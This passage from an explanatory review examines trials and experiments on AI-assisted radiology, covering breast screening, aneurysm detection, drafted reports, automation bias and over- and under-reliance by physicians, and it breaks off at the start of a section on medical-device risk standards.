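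MASAI also tested its procedure as a whole, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall. Hernström and colleagues explain that they showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is very rare among low-scoring mammograms should raise fewer false alarms there, and they should look more carefully when a score is high. The radiologist's reading is then no longer independent of the AI's, but the trial suggests that the benefits outweighed this loss of independence in this case.

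The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag, despite the instruction to recall unless the flag was obviously wrong. If they had recalled all of them, there would have been considerably more false alarms. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms, and less experienced readers may not be as good at overruling a high score.

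Practice with the tool may also have helped. After the first 80,000 women, the AI group had found 20% more cancers than the control group, and by the end of the trial it had found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the tool and came to trust it as they learned what happened to the women they had recalled. The increase could also be due to chance.

### What the 12% reduction in interval cancers means

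In the MASAI trial, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% lower than the control group's rate of 1.76. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial and did not establish that AI reduces the rate. A real reduction would be valuable because interval cancers tend to be aggressive.

A superiority trial tests whether a new procedure is better than the old one, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers because they judged that somewhat more of these cancers could be acceptable if AI greatly reduced radiologists' reading time.

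The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. With 93 interval cancers in the control group, that interval corresponds to about 60 to 110 in the AI group. The top of this range is just below the non-inferiority margin of about 112, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The range also includes 93, so the result is consistent with no difference. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 41% of the time.

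The data are compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in interval cancers to an increase of nearly a fifth. The best single estimate is a 12% reduction, but it is very uncertain. In absolute terms, this is 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the range as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

Hall's article describes the trial's decreases in interval cancers as significant, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the 12% decrease non-significant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues only describe them and do not claim that they are more than chance.

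Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355). This difference was statistically significant, although the difference in interval cancers was not. Sensitivity can differ significantly when interval cancers do not because it also depends on the number of cancers found at screening. The researchers divided that number by the total of screening-detected and interval cancers.

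Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. Doctors therefore diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, although randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light in that time without AI. They all raise the calculated sensitivity. Radiologists found some of them early, which is the purpose of screening, but others may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman.

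The additional cancers could reflect earlier detection or overdiagnosis, and there is evidence for each. The AI group had 58 more invasive cancers of 20 mm or less but no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are still confined to where they began and are the classic candidates for overdiagnosis. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Later screening rounds could settle the question. If AI finds cancers early, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find in those rounds, especially advanced ones.

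MASAI did not measure deaths, but Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". If she is right, the trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading won't cause many additional deaths, and weaker evidence that it will prevent deaths.

### Routine screening in Germany

The German study PRAIM was over four times as large as MASAI and closer to everyday practice, but its evidence is weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 radiologists at 12 sites who read the mammograms of 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each time, each of them could choose between an ordinary viewer and one with AI from the company Vara.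 The researchers counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists had used the AI viewer.

The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms, more than half of the total, as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these mammograms without help, and the viewer showed an alert with a suggested location only if the radiologist judged one unsuspicious.

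The alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it and changed their assessment 1,077 times, or 48%, and 204 of the women in these cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may overstate the software's contribution, since the second radiologist could have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Without two or three years of follow-up, the researchers could not tell how many rejections were mistakes. The radiologists also found 20 cancers among the mammograms in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal.

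The main result was 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The researchers had to estimate these rates with a statistical model, rather than use the rates they counted, because of how the radiologists behaved.

Radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in the case list before opening a case. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms quickly in the AI viewer and then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked useful functions such as zooming all four images at once. The control group therefore tended to receive the harder cases, which included more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this from the radiologists during the study and had to replace their planned analysis.

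The new analysis estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use AI on a mammogram with a given tag. It then gave the most weight to mammograms that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
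| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancers found and turns a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. It may well be correct, since the same analysis of a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, found a difference of only 0.8%. But such an adjustment can correct only for influences that researchers know about and have recorded. If some radiologists also chose the viewer after a glance at the image, the result could still be wrong. MASAI's study counts for more, although it is smaller, because randomisation accounts for such habits even when nobody knows about them.

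PRAIM also raises more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. About 60% of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which is still confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, but the confidence interval included zero.

Every radiologist who used the AI viewer in PRAIM first received training in what its tags and alerts meant. The study had no untrained users for comparison, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

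Reports from other countries describe similar results. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Pickover (2026) reports in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload by third* that AI could increase detection by 10.4%, according to a trial in Britain.

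### Brain aneurysms and drafted reports

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the case for AI is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, which both have randomised trials. Evidence for other uses of imaging AI often comes from weaker study designs, as did two results from 2026.

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery wall that may cause no symptoms until it bursts. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American health system, ran an FDA-cleared Aidoc tool on 3,856 scans of head arteries. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the tool identified 55 cases of aneurysm that radiologists had not reported, "a 39% relative increase in detection". The tool's sensitivity was 84.6%, against 71.8% for the radiologists. But the radiologists were right more often when they reported an aneurysm, 92.7% of the time against 78.2% for the tool.

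The radiologists in this study never saw the tool's output. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the tool's and calculated how many aneurysms the two would find together, so the 39% gain assumes that a radiologist accepts every correct flag. The percentages imply that the tool also raised about 46 false alarms. A radiologist using it would have had to distinguish the 55 true flags from these false alarms, and still find the roughly 30 aneurysms that radiologists found and the tool missed.

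The sensitivities are probably too high as well. The published figures fit a total of 195 scans with an aneurysm, of which radiologists reported 140 and the tool flagged 165. If the tool alone found 55 and the radiologists alone found 30, both found 110. These three groups account for all 195, leaving none that both missed. That would be surprising among 3,856 scans, so the study probably had no way of finding aneurysms that both missed.

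The other result concerns First Read, Aidoc's investigational tool for drafting whole reports. Aidoc released a preliminary evaluation in November 2026, which Imaging Technology News published as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had started from an AI draft. The discrepancy rates below count the disagreements that reviewers judged likely to matter clinically.

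| | With AI draft | Without AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the CT report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Reviewer agreed with the chest X-ray report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Important discrepancy, CT | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Important discrepancy, chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc describes the differences as relative reductions of 45% and 31%. In absolute terms, they are 2 fewer important discrepancies per 100 CT reports and 1.5 fewer per 100 X-ray reports, which would still affect many patients if the result holds up. Blinding the reviewers kept their opinion of AI out of the ratings, but a reviewer's agreement does not prove a diagnosis correct. If the draft, the radiologist and the reviewer all miss the same small tumour, the report counts as a success. If radiologists could choose which cases to read with a draft, the same kind of selection that distorted PRAIM's raw figures could also distort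 this comparison.

Drafts may also save time. The radiologist Nina Kottler reported efficiency gains of 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports, according to Hall (2026) in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*.

### Better than the physician, worse than the machine

Nearly all of these studies compare physicians with AI to physicians without it. A stricter test is whether the physician and the AI together also do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied both tests in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

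In the meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. By the usual convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

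One set of experiments produced both patterns with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, but they would have done better by copying the AI's answer every time.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A physician and an AI each give a yes-or-no diagnosis in 1,000 cases. Alone, the physician is right in 800 and the AI in 900. The physician then sees the AI's answer in each case and makes the final decision.

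| First answers | Cases | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 750 | 750 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | 100 |
| Only the physician right | 50 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 |

With the AI's help, the physician is right in 880 cases, 80 more than without the AI and 20 fewer than the AI alone. The AI can change the result only in the 200 cases where the two disagree, because the physician keeps the shared answer in the rest. The physician accepted the AI's answer in 120 of the disagreements and was right to do so in 100, which is why the total rose from 800. The physician overruled the AI in the other 80 and was right in only 30.

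When two yes-or-no answers differ, one of them must be right, so a physician using the AI beats the AI alone only if more than half of the physician's overrides are correct. In this example, the AI is right in three out of four disagreements, so a physician who overruled it at random would be right a quarter of the time. This physician was right in 37.5% of overrides, which shows some skill in telling good advice from bad, but not enough to beat the AI. If the physician had always chosen the right answer when the two disagreed, the total would have been 950.

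When the physician is more accurate than the AI, the physician is right in most disagreements, so overruling the AI is a sensible default. To diagnose better with the AI than alone, the physician then needs to recognise only some of the cases where the AI is right. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspect that people who are better at a task are better at judging when to trust advice about it. Experiments test that judgement directly by giving physicians deliberately wrong advice.

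Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis. But the results varied widely between experiments, and many participants had no expertise in the task. Radiologists have years of training and often know the patient's history, which the AI may lack. So the average of 0.23 is not a reliable forecast for a radiology department.

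Later work supports the general pattern, with some limits. The correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled also helps explain the pattern. Trials of physicians using language models have extended the question from images to written cases.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of breast screening, is one of the few clinical studies to include AI alone. According to *Ten Years*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The combination did slightly better than AI alone, although the confidence intervals overlap. The AI replaced one of the two readers instead of advising a radiologist who could overrule it, so the radiologist could add findings without first having to reject the AI's advice.

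The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI from 2023 or earlier. As the tools improve, there will presumably be more tasks on which AI alone does better, and physicians will need better reasons to overrule it. This prospect has led to proposals to let AI decide some cases by itself. But whether AI or a physician does better alone also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the aneurysm study, the AI missed fewer aneurysms, while the radiologists raised fewer false alarms.

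## How do physicians respond when the AI is right and when it is wrong?

Physicians become more accurate when the AI's advice is correct and less accurate when it is wrong, so an average over all cases can hide two large, opposite effects. If a tool leaves average accuracy unchanged, physicians may be ignoring it, or they may be using it to correct many of their own errors while adopting just as many of the AI's.

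### Measuring reliance

To separate the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice, researchers compare physicians' decisions under each with decisions made about the same cases without AI. They need the unaided decisions because a physician who agrees with incorrect advice might have made the same mistake without it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms on MRI scans of the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, the most experienced readers suspected an aneurysm to some degree in 11 of 30 readings, both with and without the marks. The inexperienced readers did so in 11 of 30 readings without the marks and 23 of 30 with them. Only those 12 extra readings count as over-reliance.

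Researchers can get an unaided reading of the same case in three ways, each with a drawback. They can ask for a first answer and then reveal the AI's advice, but people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given, so this can understate the influence of marks that are on the screen from the start. They can have each physician read the case twice, weeks apart, but the physician may remember it. Or they can give the aided and unaided versions to different physicians, which avoids the memory problem but requires many physicians because their skill varies so much.

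### The break-even accuracy

Let *a* be physicians' accuracy without AI, *r* their accuracy when the AI's advice is right, and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the physicians who use it are right in this share of all cases:

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

The AI helps on average if the result is greater than *a*. As long as *r* is greater than *w*, that happens when

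*p* > (*a* − *w*) ÷ (*r* − *w*)

Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time alone, 90% of the time with right advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. Right advice then raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 35, so the tool has to be right in more than 35 ÷ (35 + 15), or 70%, of cases to improve their accuracy overall. A tool that was right 60% of the time would lower their accuracy to 70%, while one that was right 95% of the time would raise it to 87.5%. Wrong advice can therefore mislead physicians badly in an experiment even though the same physicians would do better with the tool in practice, where it is wrong much less often.

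The rule assumes that physicians working alone would do equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, but some scans are hard for both physicians and the AI. If unaided physicians were right in only 50% of the cases the AI gets wrong, wrong advice would lower their accuracy by 10 percentage points instead of 35.

A physician's *r* and *w* can also change. Someone who has seen a tool be right for months may check it less. If that lowered *w* from 40% to 10%, the break-even accuracy in the example would rise from 70% to 81%. The rule also counts all errors equally, so a screening programme would do better to apply it separately to women with cancer and women without.

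### The Cologne experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) reports the best-known measurement of *r* and *w*. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image is. The category guides what happens next, from routine screening to a biopsy. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

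| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists in all three experience groups did almost equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but even they chose the wrong category more often than the right one. Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

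The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a hospital. The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The high error rate could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a good tool, in which case the experiment understates the problem.

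Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers also acknowledged not testing the radiologists without AI. The radiologists may have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway, so the whole drop from 80% to 20% can't be attributed to the advice. The break-even accuracy can't be calculated either without knowing how they would have scored alone. A tool would need to be right 67% of the time to help the inexperienced radiologists if they would have scored 60% alone, and 84% of the time if they would have scored 70%.

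### Missed cancers and false marks

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial system from Lunit. The researchers had deliberately picked many cases that the system got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked the mammograms of 14 women who did not have cancer.

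On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On mammograms the AI had falsely marked, however, their specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. Even without AI, the readers had wrongly flagged most of these cancer-free mammograms.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case that may help explain the improvement. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without AI, but only two did when they saw the marks. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

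Another possible explanation is that readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, since the unaided reading always came first. They would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as the researchers found. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second when they read the missed cancers with AI (0.44 compared with 0.47). They may have searched less because there was no mark, but people may also search less when they see an image for the second time.

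If the effect is real, it makes sense that a missing mark does more harm than a false one. A radiologist can check a false mark by looking at the spot, but has no hint of where to look when a mark is missing. The researchers therefore want developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false marks. But reading takes longer when a tool marks more spots. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

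The AI was wrong in 28 of these 60 cases, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether readers benefit from the tool overall. Another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested radiologists on 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer. Their average accuracy across all thresholds was higher with a commercial AI system than without. The two results are compatible under the break-even rule, because a tool can be dangerous in the cases it gets wrong and still be worth having.

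### How much experience protects

Experience helped in the Cologne and aneurysm experiments, and it made an even bigger difference in a study of radiology residents, physicians training to become radiologists. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

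The ten early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The early-stage residents seem to have noticed a problem when the AI's estimate was wrong, but didn't know enough to act on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 4 when the estimate was right and 3 when it was wrong, compared with 5 and 1 for the advanced residents.

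These residents worked from written descriptions, so they were spared the hard work of finding and describing the lesion. The advanced group might well have been easier to mislead if they had read the images themselves. The groups also differed in their training in breast imaging, not in AI, and deliberate errors in a language model's output have misled physicians who had taken a course in AI.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested their software, which highlights behaviours in a child's medical records that may point to autism and suggests a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees never reached the right answer, while fully trained clinicians did so two-thirds of the time. But the published percentages imply that the software was wrong in only ten of the 42 decisions made with its help, so trainees can have made only a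 few of those ten. The trained clinicians were also right less often when the software was right (56%) than when it was wrong (67%). A real effect in that direction would be very odd, which suggests that chance has a large influence on these numbers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so a junior doctor who defers to a mistaken AI may be no more gullible about machines than about senior colleagues.

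### Discounting good advice

Physicians also reject correct advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) surveyed 231 physicians working in Turkish emergency departments. The physicians checked 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, then saw the output of a commercial AI tool and said whether they would order a CT scan. The survey included only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so it measures only how physicians respond to correct advice.

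In the subtle cases, physicians first answered 339 times that there was no collapsed lung. After seeing the alert, they ordered a CT scan 211 of those times (62%) and did not the other 128 times. Some of the 128 may not be under-reliance, because the second question was about the scan, not the diagnosis, and a physician might have accepted the alert but seen no need for a CT. The two answers also contradicted each other in 30% of all responses, as when a physician diagnosed a collapsed lung and then said that the AI had persuaded them to drop the CT.

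Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied under-reliance on AI in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of various diseases. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predicted probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

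The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve their accuracy.

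To find out what went wrong, the researchers had some of the radiologists assess the same patients with and without the AI. The assessment without AI shows what the radiologist had concluded from their own evidence. The researchers used the readings made without AI to estimate how likely disease was for each combination of a radiologist's own assessment and the AI's prediction, which the radiologist had not seen. Someone who combined the two perfectly would report this probability. The researchers compared it with the probability the radiologist reported after seeing the AI's prediction to work out how much weight the radiologist had given to each source.

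Perfect reasoners can't do worse on average when they get more information, because they can always ignore it. Since the AI did harm in some cases, the radiologists must have been combining the information badly. In the model that best fits the data, they make two mistakes. They give the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treat the two as independent, although both come largely from the same X-ray.

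In a made-up example of how the mistakes interact, a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's prediction, taken on its own, should multiply those odds by 6. The radiologist gives it half the proper weight, which means multiplying the odds by the square root of 6, about 2.4, and ends up at 38%.

| What the AI's prediction is based on | Correct probability | Radiologist who gives it half weight | Radiologist who gives it full weight |
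|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the radiologist has not used | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| The same shadow the radiologist has already considered | 20% | 38% | 60% |

In the first row, the cautious radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough, and still does better than without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting on its own never makes the AI harmful. In the second row, the AI adds no new information, so the radiologist should have stayed at 20%. Using the AI does harm here, most of all to the radiologist who trusts it fully.

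Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help in the first situation and hurt in the second. They would have to learn to ask whether the AI has detected something they have not, which its output rarely shows. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more patients would be best served by a radiologist with AI.

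The experiment has limits too. The AI is a research classifier published in 2019, and the radiologists did not have the months of practice with it that they would get in a hospital. They also estimated probabilities, which radiologists do not normally do when they report a scan.

The results are compatible with the Cologne experiment, where radiologists seemed to trust the AI far too much, because the same physician can rely on AI too little in some cases and too much in others. A physician who gives all advice the same moderate weight will gain too little when the AI is right and lose too much when it is wrong. Both problems come from being unable to tell good advice from bad, so changing the overall level of trust reduces one problem but worsens the other.

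### Five years of lung-clot alerts

Researchers running an experiment know which advice is wrong, but hospitals often record only whether the radiologist agreed with the tool. The lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from before and after the AI was introduced. Of these, 62,915 scans and 187 radiologists are from the period with AI.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive flags in the first year after it was introduced. The rate fell to 12% by the second year and stayed at roughly that level. When the tool found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one anyway in only 2% to 3% of scans throughout.

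The fall may have occurred because radiologists learned from experience that the tool was usually right and stopped rejecting correct flags, or because they stopped checking the flags. In the following hypothetical example, 85 of every 100 positive flags are correct.

| | Right flags rejected, of 85 | Wrong flags rejected, of 15 | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 0 | 12 | 12 |
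| Second year, if they merely deferred more | 7 | 5 | 12 |

In both versions of the second year, radiologists reject 12% of flags. If they have learned, they catch as many false alarms as before and accept every real clot the tool finds. If they have only become more deferential, they accept 10 false alarms instead of 3, and those patients may take blood thinners they don't need. Deference would still raise correct decisions slightly, from 79 to 83, because most flags are right. Overall accuracy could therefore improve while radiologists became worse at catching the tool's errors.

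Other changes could also have contributed. The vendor improved the software's interface during the period, and the group of radiologists changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have pressured radiologists to agree with the tool, for fear of being sued over a missed clot.

The study's evidence beyond agreement rates is inconclusive. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after the tool arrived, so there was no obvious surge in false diagnoses, but a decline in some other kind of diagnosis could have hidden an increase. Death rates were also roughly unchanged.

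Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they were presumably not typical. When the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot but the tool had detected none, the radiologist and the tool agreed that 54% of the repeat scans showed no clot. The radiologist could have been wrong the first time, or treatment could have dissolved the clot.

Individual radiologists differed widely from these averages. Some rejected half of the positive flags even after years of using the AI, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women rejected 11.6% of positive flags and men 18.0%. Years of experience made no clear difference, unlike in the experiments with deliberately wrong advice.

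Some of this spread is probably chance. The median radiologist in the AI period read 5.4 of these scans a month, which means only about seven positive flags a year. Even if every radiologist had the same 15% chance of rejecting each flag, about 1 in 14 of those with seven flags would reject three or more and appear to distrust the tool.

A stable rejection rate can have different causes in different people. Radiologists who looked at the alert previews about a quarter of the time agreed with 91% of positive flags. Those who rarely looked and those who looked most often each agreed with only 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked were bypassing the tool, while those who looked most often were checking it closely. A hospital that monitored only agreement would see no difference between these two groups.

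To distinguish learning from growing automation bias, a hospital would need the true diagnosis for a sample of flagged scans from each year. An expert panel could review both the flags that radiologists accepted and those they rejected. The share of wrong flags that radiologists caught would hold steady or rise if they were learning and fall if they were becoming complacent.

Trials can answer the question more directly, but few are designed to. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people use the advice differently as they gain experience with it.

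Researchers often choose at random, case by case, whether the physician sees the AI's output. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give the wrong answer, because habits formed with the AI carry over into the cases without it. They propose a trial in which some physicians have the AI throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. On any given day, researchers can then compare physicians who have used the AI from the beginning with physicians who are seeing it for the first time. If the long-term users' patients do better, the physicians have learned to use the tool well, but if the patients do worse, the physicians have grown careless with familiarity or begun to ignore the alerts.

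### When outcomes contradict the AI

On an optimistic reading of the lung-clot study, radiologists saw what happened to their patients and adjusted their trust in the tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can learn from outcomes in this way, under conditions that should have made it easy. The participants were 223 people recruited online who said they worked as doctors, 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second.

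Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had.

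The best policy was therefore to treat everyone. Physicians treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients but only 56% of the "low sensitivity" ones. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but the average rating was 69.5 for "high sensitivity" patients and 51 for "low sensitivity" ones. The average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, which would have meant about seven fewer recoveries.

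In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still accepted the false "high sensitivity" label, giving the drug to 78% of patients with that label and 37% of the others. They also came to believe that the drug worked. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports average effectiveness ratings of 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was 0 for both.

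The more closely physicians follow the AI's label, the fewer untreated patients they have for judging whether a treatment works. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, and about 16 of those treated recovered. About five of the seven or so untreated patients also recovered, a similar rate, which suggested that the drug did not work. Physicians had to compare the two rates to notice this, because the recoveries among treated patients alone made the drug look effective.

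In the first experiment, participants reported how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how strongly the labels influenced their treatment decisions, so asking physicians how much they trust AI would not have identified those at risk.

The task was very artificial. Physicians had no medical history or test results to compare with the label, and the researchers did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI, so it was reasonable to trust the label at first. No comparison group received labels from another source. An earlier study by the same team found a similar effect among members of the public using labels it did not attribute to AI, so the problem may lie in how people learn from any label rather than in a special faith in AI. The experiments also concerned treatment rather than image reading, where a radiologist can at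 least look at the image again.

Still, these physicians had a great advantage over radiologists because they learned the outcome of every decision within seconds. A radiologist who accepts a false flag for a clot may never learn of the mistake, because the patient takes blood thinners and, when no clot appears later, the treatment seems to have worked. If physicians miss an AI's errors even with complete and immediate feedback, hospitals have little reason to expect that experience alone will teach them to notice those errors.

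## Why do regulators count training as a way to reduce risk?

If physicians do not learn from experience to notice an AI's errors, patients need another safeguard. Medical device law requires the manufacturer to decide what it should be before selling the device. The manufacturer can count user training as a safeguard, but only after doing what it can to make the device itself safer.

### How a manufacturer estimates a risk

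Manufacturers in most countries follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same definition, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The manufacturer first lists the hazards, or possible sources of harm. One hazard of a lung-clot tool is that it may report "no clot detected" on a scan that shows a clot. The radiologist still reads the scan, so the patient is in danger only if the radiologist also overlooks the clot. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate how often both errors happen together.

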